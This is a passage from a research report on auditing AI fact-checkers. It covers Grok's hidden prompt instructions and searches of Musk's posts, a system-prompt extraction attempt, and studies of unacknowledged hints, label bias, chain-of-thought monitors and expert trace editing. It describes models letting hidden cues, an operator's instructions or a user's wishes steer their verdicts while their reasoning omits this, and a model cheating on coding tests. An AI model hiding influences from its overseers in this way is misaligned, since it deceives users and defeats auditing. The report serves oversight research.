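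The case that Grok's Musk searches were an uninstructed habit also depends on having seen all the instructions. The prompts that Willison obtained are good evidence for it, but they may not be complete. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, he points out that when xAI explained a series of antisemitic posts Grok had written earlier that July, it quoted a system prompt line that is missing from its published prompt history.

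The February case is also more relevant to fact-checking than the July one. Who spreads the most misinformation is at least partly a factual question, and the February instruction removed evidence that bore on it. The reported July questions were about opinions and preferences, such as whom to support in a war or an election. Nothing in these reports shows Grok consulting Musk before rating a claim that can be checked against records, such as a claim that a city's murder rate doubled.

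### False leads and faults found by other routes

What a chatbot displays about itself can also mislead. On 12 July 2025, Willison passed on a report about Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok 4 that spends longer on each question. A user had asked for its system prompt and was told that it could not be shown. The user then asked whether the prompt contained explicit instructions against revealing it, and Grok answered "Yes". This looked like proof of secrecy, but Willison soon added that the website might have failed to display the prompt because it contained formatting tags. When another user got round the problem, a prompt did appear. Willison warned that Heavy might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt through a web search and printed that instead, but he could not tell because Heavy showed so little of its working.

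When AFP asked Grok whether its programming included instructions to consult Musk, it got another kind of misleading answer. Grok replied that this was not "a default or mandated step". That may well have been true, since it agrees with the prompts that Willison saw. But a reader would have taken it as reassurance that Grok did not consult Musk, which AFP had just seen it do.

People found other faults in Grok without reading its reasoning. For several hours in May 2025, its political answers changed in ways that Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* calls impossible to ignore, and users could see the change in the replies themselves. Later that year, 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website was exposing the instructions for several of its characters, including one instructed to convince users that a secret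 global cabal controls the world.

An auditor can't use these cases to estimate what share of faults traces reveal, because nobody knows how many faults left no sign. If an operator secretly changed ten instructions and only one surfaced in displayed text, the public record would contain one discovery, just as it would if the operator had made only one change. The record also overrepresents faults that attract attention. Many people had a reason to test how Grok treated its famous owner, and they posted what they found to a large audience. A slant against a small party in a regional election might leave equally clear signs that nobody reads.

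### What outsiders can read now

Readers of a public reply from Grok or Perplexity, or of a note displayed on X, see only the justification and any links it includes. An auditor who wants more must usually ask the question again through an API, which lets a developer's software use the model. The API returns records of the new run, which may differ from the run that produced the public verdict.

The new run may also use different instructions. In sample code for Grok's API, the developer writes the system prompt. The February instruction was in the prompt for xAI's own product, so a test through the API could have missed it.

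The company that makes Grok used to give more access to the model's reasoning. Box, which offers other firms' models to its customers, listed Grok 3 Mini in April 2025 with its raw thinking traces accessible. Grok 4.7, released in September 2026, supplies a summary of its trace, according to *Reasoning*, a documentation page from SpaceXSI, as the company is now called. The company encrypts the original reasoning, which outside developers can send back so that the model can continue its work, but can't read. Google Cloud's *Reasoning for Grok Models* describes even less access for the Grok models that Google hosts. The response includes the length of the reasoning but has no separate field for its text.

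By 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic were also supplying summaries in place of most original traces. One motive for withholding the originals is commercial. Musk said in February 2025 that xAI would hide some of Grok 3's thoughts to stop competitors from training their own models on them, eWeek reported. Even the people who exposed the two Grok faults may not have seen the complete reasoning. The display Willison copied has short bullet points under headings and looks more like a summary than an original trace.

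A summary of a reasoning trace can look like the full trace. SpaceXSI's documentation includes a sample summary in which Grok calculates the speed of an object thrown from a cliff. The summary is in the first person, goes through the equations and ends with a check of the result, "Yes, that makes sense." A reader could not tell from its style that text is missing. If the summary of a political fact-check read as smoothly, an auditor could easily mistake it for the full trace.

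**Searches.** Tool logs have remained more open. SpaceXSI returns a list of every tool call that Grok attempted, including failures, with the terms it used, and a separate count of the successful calls. Suppose an audit finds that a fact-checker rated the murder claim "true" based only on the newspaper article. If the list shows a failed attempt to search for the police table, the cause was probably a technical fault, but if it shows no attempt, the model never searched for the table.

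OpenAI's *Web search* describes similar records for its API, which distinguish between running a search, opening a page and looking for text within a page. These records usually include the search terms. A 2025 version of Anthropic's documentation shows responses containing the address and title of each cited page, the cited passage and the number of searches.

| Where the auditor looks | Reasoning | Searches |
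|---|---|---|
| Public reply or displayed note | None | Links in the text |
| Grok 4.7 through its own API | Summary and encrypted original | All attempted calls with their terms |
| OpenAI's API | Summary | Searches, usually with terms, and pages opened |
| Anthropic's API (2025) | Summary | Cited pages, passages and number of searches |
| Open-weight model run by the auditor | Full trace | Whatever the auditor's software records |

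Under these arrangements, an auditor could detect one of the two Grok faults more easily than the other. A search for posts from Musk's account would still appear among the tool calls, even if the summary left it out. An instruction to ignore certain sources might not show up in the tool calls, because the model could run the same searches and then disregard some of the results. The auditor would then have to rely on the summary mentioning the instruction or the model printing its prompt.

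Auditors get the most access with open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained network for anyone to run. An auditor can read the whole trace, keep the instructions constant and repeat a check as often as needed. But to reconstruct someone else's verdict, the auditor also needs the operator's prompt and the documents that the search returned that day. For an AI note writer, the operator is the person who can save those records. Li and Bakker could examine each stage of their system because they ran it themselves, but readers of their notes on X didn't have that access.

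### Whether EU rules reach the records

The European Union's Digital Services Act lets some outsiders see records that a company keeps private. Its strictest duties apply to platforms that the European Commission has designated as very large, such as X. Article 37 requires these platforms to pay for an independent audit every year and to give the auditors access to all relevant data. The audit examines whether the platform meets its duties under the Act, including its duty to assess risks to elections and public debate, but not whether individual verdicts are correct.

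Article 40 lets researchers apply to a national regulator for access to a platform's data. The regulator must approve the researchers, and their work must help detect or understand systemic risks in the EU or assess what the platform does about those risks. The article does not mention reasoning traces, but its wording is broad enough that researchers studying Grok's political verdicts on X could plausibly ask for traces, prompts and tool logs. The platform can object that it does not have the data, or that releasing it would endanger security or trade secrets. A company that encrypts its reasoning traces to keep them from competitors would have an obvious reason to raise the second objection.

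These provisions apply to platforms rather than models. Researchers might use them to obtain records of Grok's replies on X, but the provisions cover a separate chatbot only if the Commission designates that service too. An independent developer who runs an AI note writer is not a very large platform, so a request to X might produce the submitted note without the trace behind it. Researchers can obtain only what a company has kept. According to SpaceXSI's documentation, the company may store reasoning from API requests on its servers to continue a conversation, but that doesn't establish how long it keeps the text or whether X keeps the reasoning behind Grok's public replies.

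## Experiments that plant a cue and check whether the reasoning mentions it

Experimenters measure how often a trace reveals an influence, which the Grok cases could not show, by adding a cue to the prompt. They see whether the answer changes and then check whether the model's text mentions the cue.

### How the experiment works

For the murder claim, the experiment would have four steps:

1. Ask the model to rate the claim without a cue. Suppose it answers "false".
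2. Ask again with one extra line, such as "A professor of criminology believes this claim is true."
3. If the answer changes to "true", count the verdict as influenced.
4. Read the trace from the second run and record whether it names the professor.

Suppose a researcher adds a cue citing a professor to 200 claims, and the cue changes 50 verdicts. If 20 of those 50 traces mention the professor, the acknowledgement rate is 40%. The other 30 verdicts, 15% of the 200, changed without any sign of the cue in the trace. An auditor needs both figures because a model that rarely follows cues can have a low acknowledgement rate and still produce few hidden errors.

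Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). They planted features such as a pattern in the positions of correct answers or an answer credited to an authority figure. These features changed the models' answers, but the models' reasoning did not mention them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues applied the method to models trained to reason at length, using six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged 25% of the hints that changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39%.

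### Results for open-weight reasoning models

Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models. The 498 multiple-choice questions came from MMLU, which covers subjects from history to medicine, and GPQA Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions. Every hint for a given question pointed to the same wrong answer. Young counted an answer as influenced if the model chose the hinted option only when the hint was present. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the trace presented the hint as a reason for the answer.

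| Hint | Influenced answers | Acknowledged in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is correct | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Tags in the prompt list this option as the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

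A sixth hint, which moved the wrong answer to the first position, influenced only 186 answers, so Young left it out of this comparison.

The models acknowledged leaked answers and grading tricks most often, but a fact-checker seldom encounters either. It does encounter expert opinions, and it may find its own earlier verdicts when it searches the web. These resemble the two kinds of hint that the models acknowledged least often. Young suggests that deferring to an expert or to an earlier answer conflicts with training that encourages independent reasoning, while safety training encourages models to discuss rule-breaking openly. The experiment did not test this explanation.

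Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. It acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If fact-checkers behave the same way, an auditor reading the trace will seldom see a shortcut that led to the right verdict.

Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of this variation. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think both have 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), but their rates were 56.3% and 81.0%.

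The models rank differently by the number of answers that a hint influenced without the trace acknowledging it. Each model answered 2,490 questions with a text hint, and the last column of this table gives that number, calculated by multiplying the influenced answers by the unacknowledged share.

| Model | Influenced answers | Acknowledgement rate | Influenced without acknowledgement |
|---|---|---|---|
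| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 899 | 89.9% | 91 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 554 | 73.1% | 149 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,193 | 74.8% | 301 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 612 | 39.7% | 369 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1,308 | 68.3% | 415 |

Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged hints far more often than Seed-1.6-Flash, but it also followed them more than twice as often. As a result, it had more cases where a hint changed the answer and the reasoning didn't mention the hint. An operator who chose between the two models by acknowledgement rate alone would pick the one with more of these unacknowledged changes.

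Young also searched the traces and the final answers separately for keywords such as "professor". On average, the keywords appeared in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. The gap was smaller for DeepSeek-R1 (95.5% and 72.5%). A keyword search is crude, but gaps this large suggest that someone who reads only a published justification will miss many influences that the trace mentions.

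### Labels that change which text a model prefers

Choosing between two texts is closer to a fact-checker's work than answering an exam question is, because a fact-checker has to decide which sources to believe. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested six models as judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3 70B. Each model read two texts, chose the better one and gave a short reason.

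The researchers took 100 pairs from each of two datasets. ELI5 contains answers to factual questions from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple language. LitBench contains short stories. After the texts, the researchers added a label for each, such as "Response 1 was written by a human author", and then ran the same pair with the labels swapped. They tested six kinds of label:

- **Source:** a human, a human expert, a language model or an unknown source
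- **Date:** 1950 or 2025
- **Author's age:** old or young
- **Author's gender:** male or female
- **Author's ethnicity:** Black or White
- **Author's education:** educated or uneducated

**Two meanings of verdict shift.** The paper's text defines the verdict shift rate as the share of pairs in which the judge changes its choice after the swap, but its tables report the difference between two selection rates. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), an earlier paper with the same design, gives both rates for one such difference. GPT-4o chose the first answer in 72% of ELI5 pairs when that answer was labeled 2025 and in 42% when it was labeled 1950, a difference of 30 percentage points.

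That difference could arise if 30 of the 100 choices moved towards the newer label and none moved the other way, or if 40 moved towards the newer label and 10 towards the older one, changing 50 in total. The figure in the tables is therefore the minimum number of changed choices. It is still the better measure of bias, because random changes in opposite directions tend to cancel out.

Date labels had large effects on the factual questions in ELI5. They shifted Gemini 13 points towards the newer answer, GPT-4o 30, Qwen 32, and Gemma and Llama 37 each. Source labels had smaller effects. Swapping "human" and "language model" moved GPT-4o, Gemini, Qwen and Llama 6 or 7 points towards the human label. GPT-4o moved 18 points when the choice was between an expert and an unknown source.

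The next table gives the share of reasons that named each label on the factual questions.

| Judge | Source | Date | Education | Age | Gender | Ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 2.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0% | 0% | 3.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0% | 0% | 7% | 7.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.5% | 46% | 58% | 8% | 0% | 25% |
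| Qwen3 235B | 2% | 57% | 76% | 0% | 0% | 46% |

Gemma and Qwen mentioned the planted date in about half of their reasons, but their judgments still shifted as much as those of the judges that never mentioned it.

The ethnicity labels produced the opposite mismatch. Gemma named them in 25% of its reasons and Qwen in 46%, but the net shifts were 0 and 3 points, respectively. A monitor that flagged every mention of an author's background would raise many false alarms about ethnicity and almost never detect the effect of the source label. The judges did not mention the gender labels, which caused no consistent shift in any of them.

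These percentages cover all the reasons a judge wrote, while Young counted only answers that a hint had changed. The percentages for Gemma and Qwen therefore don't show how often the models mentioned the date when it decided their choice.

The judges mentioned labels less often when they compared stories. The rate for date labels fell to 0% for Gemma and 5% for Qwen. Claude 3 Haiku shifted 71 points towards the newer story but never mentioned the date. Qwen shifted 74 points towards the educated author and mentioned education in 13% of its reasons.

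Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that open-ended tasks make these biases stronger. This holds for source labels, where the shifts on stories ranged from 7 to 45 points. For dates, however, five of the six judges shifted more on the factual questions, so an auditor can't assume that a factual task protects a model from irrelevant labels.

The near-zero rates apply to justifications, not reasoning traces. Each judge gave its choice in one field and a brief explanation in the next, so it had normally settled on a choice before it began to explain. The instructions also told it to consider correctness and clarity, which encourages an explanation about content. GPT-OSS-120B never mentioned hints in its final answers but mentioned most of them in its traces, and a judge's trace might likewise mention cues that its justification omits.

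The judges are also several generations old, and 100 pairs is a small sample. A shift of 6 points is a net change of six choices, which could easily be chance. The zeros are more reliable, because a judge that names a label in none of 200 reasons probably has a true naming rate below about 1.5%.

A preference for the newer answer is sometimes fair. The judges had no evidence that the researchers had invented the labels, and an explanation of genetics from 2025 probably is more reliable than one from 1950. A preference for newer stories is harder to defend.

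*The Silent Judge* reports no acknowledgements of the planted cues for GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash. It shares three authors, both datasets and most of its GPT-4o figures with the 2026 paper, so it looks like an earlier stage of the same project and adds little independent support.

### The dispute over measuring acknowledgement

Researchers disagree about what counts as acknowledging a cue, and the choice can change the results a great deal. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), Young applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 influenced answers:

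- A keyword search found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of the traces.
- The same search, followed by a vote of three language models on the traces without a match, gave 82.6%.
- Claude Sonnet 4, working alone, gave 69.7%.

The combined method and Claude Sonnet 4 differed most on the hints about a professor, counting 97.3% and 53.9% of them as acknowledged, respectively. In 883 cases only the combined method found an acknowledgement, and in 2 cases only Claude Sonnet 4 did.

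This is because the two methods apply different standards. The tested model might write that the professor suggested B, work through the chemistry, and conclude that the answer is B. The keyword search counts this as an acknowledgement because the trace mentions the professor. Claude Sonnet 4 does not, because the trace gives the chemistry as the reason for the answer. But the tested model had given a different answer before it saw the hint, so its claim to have worked out the answer independently is suspect.

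An auditor may want both standards. A mention of the cue is enough to select a verdict for a paired test, but a passing mention followed by an unrelated argument could mislead an auditor who wants to know why the model reached its verdict.

The models' ranking also depended on the classifier. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 with the combined method and seventh with Claude Sonnet 4, while OLMo-3.1-32B-Think rose from ninth to third. Young had no human labels to show which classifier was right. Published rates from different studies are even harder to compare. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Chen and colleagues' study, and 74.8% or 94.8% in Young's, depending on the classifier. Young's hints were more explicit and the model may have changed between the studies, so the classifier accounts for only part of the difference.

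Answers can also change by chance. Young ran each question once without a hint and once with each hint, using settings meant to reduce random variation, but some answers may still have changed for reasons unrelated to the hint. In those cases, a trace that omits the hint is accurate. Suppose a party label appears to change 36 verdicts and 10 of the traces name the party, an acknowledgement rate of 28%. If two identical runs without the label differ in 12 similar cases, the label caused only about 24 of the changes, and the true rate could be as high as 42%.

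Zaman and Srivastava, whose work Young cites, argue that reasoning can be faithful even if it never mentions the hint. Suppose the professor's opinion leads a fact-checker to look harder for evidence that murders doubled. It finds the newspaper article, reasons from the figures of 8 and 16, and answers "true". The written reasoning produced the verdict, and removing it might change the answer, even though it never mentions the professor.

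This argument weakens the claim that a trace plays no part in reaching the verdict if it omits the cue, but it doesn't help an auditor who is looking for bias. If the candidate's party had prompted the same selective search, the trace would contain a real step towards the verdict but not mention the party's influence.

Models' internal activity also suggests that written reasoning can omit concepts that affect the answer. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied five models with a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, which the paper treats as concepts. Removing the concepts that were active both when a model answered directly and when it reasoned first made its answer less probable, while removing random concepts had little effect. In a case study, the reasoning did not always mention the important concepts. This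 result does not depend on a planted hint, but the models were small, with at most 9 billion parameters.

### OpenAI's tests and the length of the reasoning

Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, avoid part of the dispute by asking only whether a monitor can predict a stated property of the model's behaviour. They work at OpenAI, which published a summary of the research as *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). Their suite has 13 evaluations of three types:

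- **Intervention tests** change the prompt and check whether a monitor can detect the effect of the change. Experiments with hints belong here.
- **Process tests** use problems that have only a few known solution methods, such as a proof that needs a particular theorem. The monitor has to find evidence that the model used one of them.
- **Outcome tests** use behaviour that software can verify. If a model passes the tests for an impossible coding task, for example, it must have cheated, and the monitor should find signs of this.

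In an intervention test, researchers run the model with and without the hint but tell the monitor that the hint was present both times. The monitor therefore has to rely on what the model wrote. This exposes monitors that would attribute the answer to the hint whatever the trace contained.

The score multiplies two rates:

score = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that detects 70% of the influenced cases and clears 90% of the others scores 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. Random guessing scores 0.25, and a monitor that flags everything scores 0. The score doesn't depend on how common influenced cases are, so researchers can use it to compare models that are influenced at different rates. But a high score doesn't mean that most flags are right, because false alarms can still outnumber correct flags when influenced cases are rare.

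Guan and colleagues found that most leading reasoning models scored fairly well on monitorability, and that scores tended to rise when a model reasoned for longer. Monitorability was generally quite low when the trace was short or missing. A monitor that saw only the trace did much better than one that saw only the model's actions and final answers.

This seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' finding that traces which left out the hint were longer than traces which named it. Young found no consistent relationship between a model's typical trace length and its acknowledgement rate. But Guan and colleagues varied the same model's reasoning effort, Chen and colleagues compared traces written by the same model, and Young compared different models. More effort could therefore make a model easier to monitor even if an unusually long trace is more likely to leave out the hint.

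This result matters to operators of fact-checkers because they often choose the model's reasoning effort. A service that answers millions of requests has reason to keep it low, since longer reasoning costs more. Guan and colleagues found that a smaller model at high effort could nearly match a larger one at low effort and was easier to monitor, but it used more total computing power. They call this extra computing power a monitorability tax.

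Averages across the suite can hide failures on particular tasks. OpenAI reports very low monitorability on Scruples, a test of whether a monitor can detect reasoning about sycophancy, the tendency to please or agree with the user. Someone who tags a chatbot under a political post may make it obvious which verdict they want. A fact-checker that went along with them would have the kind of fault that was hardest to detect with OpenAI's monitor.

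The researchers also asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used the hint meaningfully. The model could still see its original trace. Monitors did better when they read the model's new reasoning about the question, especially if the original run had used little effort. They gained less when they read only its answer to the follow-up. OpenAI describes these results as preliminary.

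An operator with full traces could ask the model "Did the candidate's party affect your verdict?" after each suspect check. Most outside auditors would not see the more useful part of the reply, the original reasoning trace, because OpenAI and several other companies withhold it. This also makes the main results hard for outsiders to check. OpenAI tested its own models with its own monitor, GPT-5 Thinking, and found that its models tended to score higher than the other companies' models it tried.

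### From exam questions to claims

None of these experiments planted a party label or asked for a verdict on a political claim, but some of their findings should still apply to fact-checkers. How often models acknowledged the cue varied with the model and the cue in every study that compared several of each, so an operator will probably need to measure this rate for the model in use instead of relying on a published one. The gap between traces and final answers appeared in all 12 of Young's models, so fact-checkers' published justifications probably also leave out influences that appear in their traces, though this is untested.

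The rates are less likely to carry over. A typical hint in these studies gives the model a complete answer, while a candidate's party at most makes one verdict seem more likely. Party labels may therefore change far fewer verdicts, so the experiment would need more runs. To collect 100 influenced verdicts, a researcher needs 250 runs if the cue changes 40% of verdicts, but 5,000 if it changes 2%.

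Acknowledgements of a party label are also harder to count. A line about a Stanford professor stands out in an exam question, so a mention of the professor in the trace is probably a response to the hint. In a political fact-check, the trace may name the candidate's party only because it restates the claim. A keyword search would count every such mention as an acknowledgement, so the auditor would also need to check whether the trace uses the party as a reason for the verdict.

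The results for source and date labels are the closest to fact-checking, which involves choosing between documents. But some uses of these labels are legitimate. A fact-checker should prefer the police table to an anonymous post, and 2025 figures to 2020 figures if the claim concerns 2025. To show that a model is using a label as a shortcut, a researcher would have to swap labels that make no difference to the evidence, such as the names of two equally reliable newspapers above the same report. Also, none of these experiments placed the cue in a web page that the model had to find for itself, which is how a fact-checker would usually encounter it.

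### Languages other than English

Fact-checkers work in many languages, but most studies of reasoning traces use English. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (Resck, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open-weight models in English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic, Bengali, Swahili and Yoruba. It used human translations of the same multiple-choice questions, with half of the subject areas testing knowledge and half testing reasoning.

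They did not plant cues. Instead, they altered the model's reasoning and measured how far the altered text changed its confidence in its original answer. One alteration replaced a single word with its opposite. Others cut the reasoning short, replaced it with dots or rewrote most of it. If z is the probability of the original answer with the intact reasoning and z′ is its probability after the change, then:

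reliance = log z − log z′

A value near zero means the model would have given the same answer without the text, and a large value means the answer depended on it.

On knowledge questions, models generally relied more on their reasoning in languages with less training text. Changing one word lowered the probability of the original answer in 4% of cases in English and 35% in Yoruba. Resck and colleagues suggest that a model can often recall the answer in English but has to work it out in Yoruba. There was no such overall trend for reasoning questions, which need some working out in any language.

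The contrast also appears in individual questions. Among the knowledge questions that a model answered correctly in both languages, the wrong word changed the answer in Yoruba alone 80 times and in English alone 9 times. For reasoning questions, the counts were 73 and 40.

An auditor may therefore learn more about how the model reached a verdict from a trace in Yoruba than from one in English, at least when the model works from memory. But the models gave a usable trace and answer for only 35% of the Yoruba questions, compared with 97% in English, and the results for the missing cases might have been different. The difference between knowledge and reasoning questions also shrank when the researchers excluded languages and models with few usable answers. The models had between 4 and 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may recall much more in Yoruba.

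Two other studies that Resck and colleagues cite had mixed results. Zhao and colleagues used mathematics problems in 11 languages and also found that answers relied more on the reasoning in languages other than English. Yazdani and colleagues studied Persian and found that the dataset and the model mattered more than the language of the prompt. But they had a language model judge whether the reasoning supported the answer, which doesn't establish that the answer depended on the reasoning.

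Greater reliance does not guarantee that a trace mentions what influenced it, so an operator would have to run the cue experiment separately in each language the service uses.

The models relied more on their reasoning in languages where they were less confident, but within a single language, less confident answers depended on it no more than confident ones. An auditor with a thousand Swahili verdicts therefore can't use low confidence to find the ones that depended on their traces.

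## Checking the reasoning against the evidence and against expert fact-checkers

Planted cues help an auditor find influences that a model leaves out of its reasoning trace. Other faults are visible in the trace, such as a misquoted study or a conclusion that the figures don't support. An auditor can find these by comparing the trace with the sources it relies on, or with an expert's reasoning about the same claim.

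### Right verdicts with inadequate reasoning

*Beyond Verdicts* (Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou, 2026) compared GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3-32B with expert reviewers at the fact-checking site Health Feedback on 84 false health claims. Each claim cited a real study that did not support it, and the reviewers had explained why. The models had to decide whether each claim represented its study correctly and explain their answer.

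Two explanations can use different words for the same argument, so the researchers converted each one into a graph. It runs from the claim through the study's design and findings to a premise that exposes the mistake, and ends with the name of a fallacy, such as hasty generalisation. An explanation that identifies two fallacies has two reasoning paths. The researchers then assessed each of the model's paths in up to three steps:

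1. **Match.** A path matched the expert's if it named the same fallacy and the corresponding pieces of text scored at least 3 out of 5 for similarity of meaning. Three language models acted as judges.
2. **Grounding.** If a path did not match, GPT-5 wrote questions about each part of it and answered them twice, once from the explanation and once from the study. One of the researchers compared the answers.
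3. **Adequacy.** The three judges scored the grounded paths for relevance to the claim and for whether they justified the verdict. A path needed full marks on both.

The later steps matter because an expert rarely lists every fault in a claim. A fact-checker might reject the murder claim because the newspaper covers only three months, while a model rejects it for a different but also sound reason, that the yearly rate rose by half.

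| | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims called incorrect, with the full study | 74.6% | 73.4% | 44.6% |
| Claims called incorrect, without the study | 84.9% | 82.1% | 76.6% |
| Paths that matched the expert's | 19.0% | 10.2% | 11.9% |
| Other paths accepted | 62.7% | 70.1% | 75.0% |
| Paths rejected | 18.3% | 19.7% | 13.1% |

The last three rows cover only explanations that came with the correct verdict, so 13% to 20% of the paths behind correct verdicts were inadequate. The share of correct verdicts with no adequate path could be lower, because a verdict may have both adequate and inadequate paths. Most of the rejected paths agreed with the study but did not fully justify the verdict.

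The verdicts depended heavily on the prompt. The full study's figures come from runs with detailed instructions. With a short prompt, GPT-5 called only 32.5% of the claims incorrect. Under the detailed instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 was often wrong but gave each claim the same verdict in all three runs, so repeating its checks would not have exposed the mistakes.

All three models called more claims incorrect without the study than with it. Every claim in the set was false, so a model that rejected every health claim would have scored 100%. The models may also have seen Health Feedback's reviews during training. A correct verdict in this experiment is therefore weak evidence that the model understood the study.

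The rejection rates are uncertain too. The researcher who checked the grounding knew which model had written each explanation, and restored many paths that the automatic comparison had rejected, raising the share of grounded paths for Qwen3-32B from 49.6% to 81.1%. The researchers also examined justifications rather than reasoning traces, so an accepted path is a good argument for the verdict but may not be how the model reached it.

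Software can check part of the reasoning more strictly. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tests a system in which models propose quotations for and against a claim, and software confirms that each quotation appears in the evidence. Another model then judges what the quotation establishes, without being shown what the proposing model used it for. The software derives a verdict from the quotations that pass.

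Even after these checks, only 77% to 81% of the verdicts were correct, depending on the models used. In an earlier trial on 100 claims, the procedure corrected three verdicts that a single model had got wrong, but the researchers read the reasoning behind those corrections and found that two relied on faulty arguments. The model may still misunderstand a quotation that has been matched to its source, since matching only rules out invented quotations.

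Pavlíček and colleagues also removed the relevant evidence and left only passages written for other claims. The systems still gave a definite verdict on 7% to 14% of claims. An auditor could do the same with the murder claim by withholding all three documents. If the model still answers "false", it can reach that verdict without the arithmetic in its trace. However, a passage written for another claim may occasionally bear on the one being checked.

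### Experts who edit the trace

An expert who finds a fault in a trace can also correct it. *CO-FACTCHECKER* (Sahnan, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for doing this. A model searches for evidence and writes a trace and a verdict. The expert comments on them in ordinary language, and a smaller model turns each comment into an edit that deletes a step, rewrites it or adds guidance at the end. The first model then continues from the edited trace and gives a new verdict.

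For the murder claim, the expert might write, "The newspaper covers only three months." The editing model would delete a step that treats the newspaper's figures as yearly totals, and the fact-checking model would have to reason from the police table instead.

In one of the researchers' examples, the model used an inauthentic source as evidence and judged a claim about a gun ban to be true. Professional fact-checkers had cited the same source only to show where the claim was spreading. They had also distinguished a ban on assault weapons from a ban on all guns. The model had the documents but lacked the background knowledge to recognise what kind of source it was reading.

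To test the system on many claims, Sahnan and colleagues replaced the expert with GPT-4o-mini, which could read the published fact-check. The table gives the verdicts' F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Feedback | ExClaim (987 claims) | AmbiguousSnopes (172 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Comments in a conversation | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Guidance added to the trace, nothing deleted or rewritten | 0.26 | 0.31 |
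| All types of edit | 0.28 | 0.32 |

The simulated expert knew the right answer, so these gains measure how well the model used correct advice. A real expert checking a new claim would not know the answer in advance. Even with this help, the scores remained low, partly because the datasets use closely related labels such as "mostly false" and "mixture". The system's lead over ordinary conversation was within the margin of error on both datasets.

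Sahnan and colleagues give a mathematical argument for editing. Suppose a trace contains a wrong step, and let L* be the lowest expected error the model can achieve once that step is gone. In a conversation, the wrong step stays in the text the model reads, so:

expected error in conversation ≥ L* + β, with β > 0

Editing can lower the expected error to L* or below by deleting the wrong step. This assumes that β is above zero, meaning that a wrong step keeps pushing the model towards the wrong verdict while it remains visible. The experiment suggests that this effect was weak, because guidance alone, with every wrong step left in place, achieved nearly all of the improvement in verdicts. Deleting and rewriting steps helped the traces more than the verdicts, and the traces agreed better with the published fact-checks afterwards.

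In a much smaller study with real people, two professional fact-checkers and three researchers tried the system. Overall, they preferred editing to conversation, but they rated the practical usefulness of working with the model at only 3.3 out of 5. They said the model often treated incomplete evidence as sufficient and speculated about the rest. It also confused people's actual words with journalists' paraphrases. In one case, the editing model misunderstood a comment, and the reasoning that followed went wrong.

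The operator of such a system should save the original trace. The edited version contains the reasoning the expert asked for, so an auditor can't use it to find out why the model gave its first verdict.

### What the standard datasets test

Researchers usually measure fact-checking models on public datasets, and Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, examined what kinds of reasoning these require. They used a collection of nine datasets in which a model reads a document and decides whether it supports a claim. GPT-4o-mini wrote traces for 30,400 examples. After reviewing 1,000 of them by hand, the researchers distinguished six kinds of reasoning:

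- finding a passage that matches or contradicts the claim
- working out what a passage implies
- noticing that the document lacks the necessary information
- combining several passages
- noticing that the claim is broader or narrower than the document
- checking a sequence of steps

Finding a matching passage was by far the most common type of reasoning, though its exact share is unclear because the paper counts 27,988 instances in a set of about 24,100 traces. Combining passages was necessary in roughly half the examples in one dataset but was much rarer overall. Checking a sequence of steps accounted for at most about 0.9% of any dataset. A high score on these datasets is therefore little evidence that a model can check the murder claim, which requires combining the police table with the census and then doing arithmetic.

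The analysis is also of little use for studying errors, because the researchers dropped the roughly 21% of traces whose label disagreed with the dataset. This removed most of the cases where GPT-4o-mini made a mistake, along with any where the dataset itself was wrong.

To study errors, Rao and Callison-Burch trained a separate one-billion-parameter model. On general claims, its most common mistake was treating shared wording as support. On scientific claims, 41.4% of its errors came from demanding explicit evidence for every detail, and on mathematical claims, 43.2% came from faulty calculation. Larger models may fail differently, but an auditor could sort their errors into the same categories.

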